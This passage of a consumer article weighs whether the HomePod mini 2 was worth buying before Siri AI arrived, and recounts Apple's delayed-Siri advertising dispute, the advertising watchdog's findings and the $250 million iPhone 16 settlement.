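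The Apple TV is more useful on its own, since it plays the same streaming services whatever phone its owner has. It's still unclear whether the 2026 model can run any of Siri AI without a paired device, so the household might pay for an assistant it can't turn on. TechRadar recommends the box mainly to people with lots of Apple devices, but also to those who care about data privacy. Google's and Amazon's boxes cost roughly half as much, and Tom's Guide preferred the assistants on both.

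Buying a phone would be an expensive way to make a $149 speaker smarter. A household that already plans to replace an old iPhone would do better to buy the phone first, since it comes with Siri AI. A compatible iPad that stays in the living room might suit some families even better, though neither purchase would help yet in the European Union.

### What happened with the iPhone 16

Apple had already sold one product on the promise of a better Siri. In June 2024 it demonstrated an assistant that could use personal context and act across apps, and when the iPhone 16 came out that September, it advertised those abilities. The television and social media commercials starred Bella Ramsey, according to AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement*. Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements in March 2025, but by then they had been running for several months,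 as Fortune (2026) reported.

The first lawsuit, *Landsheft v. Apple*, came the same month. Buyers accused Apple of false advertising, fraud and breach of warranty, among other things. Seven similar cases eventually joined it, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), posted online by Clarkson Law Firm, one of the firms representing the buyers. The buyers argued that Apple had tried to reverse a decline in iPhone sales by promoting abilities that did not exist. Apple denied all of it and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the buyers had not shown they relied on any misstatement.

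The National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog within the nonprofit BBB National Programs, also reviewed the same campaign. It can recommend changes to American advertisements but cannot fine anybody. It published its decision in April 2025, in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025).

Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of features that it released in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The division found that readers would reasonably take the heading to cover everything below it, and that Apple's footnotes were not clear enough or close enough to the claims they qualified.

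The new Siri abilities appeared under the same heading, but the division never ruled on them because Apple changed the wording during the inquiry and permanently dropped a video called "More Personal Siri". Apple disagreed with the findings about the features it had since released, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

Apple and the buyers signed a settlement to end the lawsuit on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. It said the dispute was about "two additional features". According to the agreement, Apple had delivered more than 20 other features and expected to add the missing Siri features at no extra cost.

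A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that this is not a finding against Apple, so no court has decided whether the advertisements broke the law. Five of the original plaintiffs had opposed the settlement because it treated all buyers alike, while they believed some had much stronger claims. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the missing Siri features were worth the same on every model.

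The settlement covers people in the United States who bought any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or a 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026) explains that to get paid, they have to confirm that they expected certain Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive them. Claims opened on 21 September 2026, a week after Apple finally released Siri AI for those phones.

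### How much buyers will get

The standard payment is $25 a phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people claim, or fall if very many do. In November, the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) gives the exact figure as $61.06, which is how much the buyers' experts estimated each person had overpaid.

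That payment looks like full compensation only because most buyers won't claim it. The settlement covers about 37 million devices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At $61.06 each, the overpayment would total nearly $2.3 billion, about nine times what Apple agreed to pay.

Lake cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that payments would fall to $25 if people claimed for about 7 million phones. This implies that roughly $175 million will be left after legal fees and other costs, which is enough to pay $61.06 on fewer than 3 million phones, or about 8 percent of those eligible. (The experts were working for the buyers, so their estimate may also be on the high side. And a settlement normally reflects the chance that the buyers would have lost.)

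Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, opt out or object. The final hearing is on 24 February 2027, and payments can't begin until the judge approves them and any appeals are over. By then, more than two years will have passed since the iPhone 16 went on sale. The settlement doesn't resolve separate shareholder lawsuits, according to Top Class Actions.

### Is the HomePod mini 2 the same story?

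Siri AI only partly justified buying the devices. In 2024, Apple advertised Siri abilities it had not yet managed to build, and took another two years to release them. In October 2026, by contrast, Siri AI was already running on the iPhone, and Apple only had to bring it to the speaker. Testers had it within seven weeks of the announcement, so Apple evidently knew how to build what it was selling.

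The disclosure was much better too. In 2025 the advertising division complained that the notices were hard to spot and too far from the claim. Apple seems to have learned from that, because it put the notice close to the claim in both the press release and the product page. A customer who read either with ordinary care would have known that the speaker did not have Siri AI yet.

This would also make a lawsuit harder. In the iPhone case, buyers have to confirm that they expected features they didn't get. Someone who bought a HomePod mini 2 after reading that the assistant would come later can hardly claim they expected it right away, though they might have a case if it never arrived.

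Apple could still have avoided the misleading word "featuring" at almost no cost, by writing that the speaker was ready for Siri AI.

Apple's decision not to give a date is harder to judge. Customers couldn't tell whether they would wait weeks or until the following summer, and Apple's history gave them some reason to fear the longer wait. But a date can also mislead people. Apple named a software version for the older Apple TVs, then released that version without Siri AI. If Apple didn't know when the speaker's software would be ready, leaving out the date was honest, but a range such as "by early 2027" would have been more helpful and quite safe for Apple.

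Even a buyer who wanted only Siri AI would lose far less from a delay of several weeks than somebody who had replaced an $800 phone. The HomePod mini 2 cost only $20 more than the original did by the summer, and that $20 also pays for a new chip and better Wi-Fi.

### Should Apple have waited?

There is a good argument for selling the speaker when Apple did. Many people wanted one for music or the smart home and wouldn't have benefited from waiting for an assistant they might never use. Those who cared about Siri AI could read the notice and hold off. Software updates can also improve a product long after the sale, as they did for owners of 2021 Apple TVs, who got an assistant that nobody had promised them when they bought the box.

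When Apple sells the hardware before the software, customers take on the risk of a delay, and they know much less than Apple about how likely one is. Reviewers can't help much because they can't test the software yet. Black Friday fell on 27 November, three days before the first beta with Siri AI, so people who bought the speaker in the sales had no independent account of how its main advertised feature worked.

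Selling early also takes some pressure off Apple, since it already has the money. The $250 million iPhone settlement is unlikely to restore much of it, because it comes to under $7 for each eligible phone. No court found that Apple broke the law, so one reader of *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) went too far in comparing such payments to a fee for breaking it.

Tsai thought $25 was little consolation for someone who bought an expensive phone for features that never came, but struggled to think of a better remedy. A longer return period would not help much, because after several months most people no longer have their old phone to go back to.

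Apple could have let customers return a HomePod mini 2 until a few weeks after Siri AI reached the public software. This would work well for a speaker, because many people who upgrade still have the original and first-time buyers can manage without one for a while. People who wanted a speaker straight away could still have bought one, and Apple would have carried more of the risk of its own delay. If the assistant is as good as advertised, few people would return the speaker.

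Without such an offer, customers are safest paying only for what a device can do on the day they buy it. By that standard, the HomePod mini 2 was a reasonable purchase in November for somebody who wanted a small Apple speaker and didn't have one, but a poor one for somebody who wanted Siri AI.
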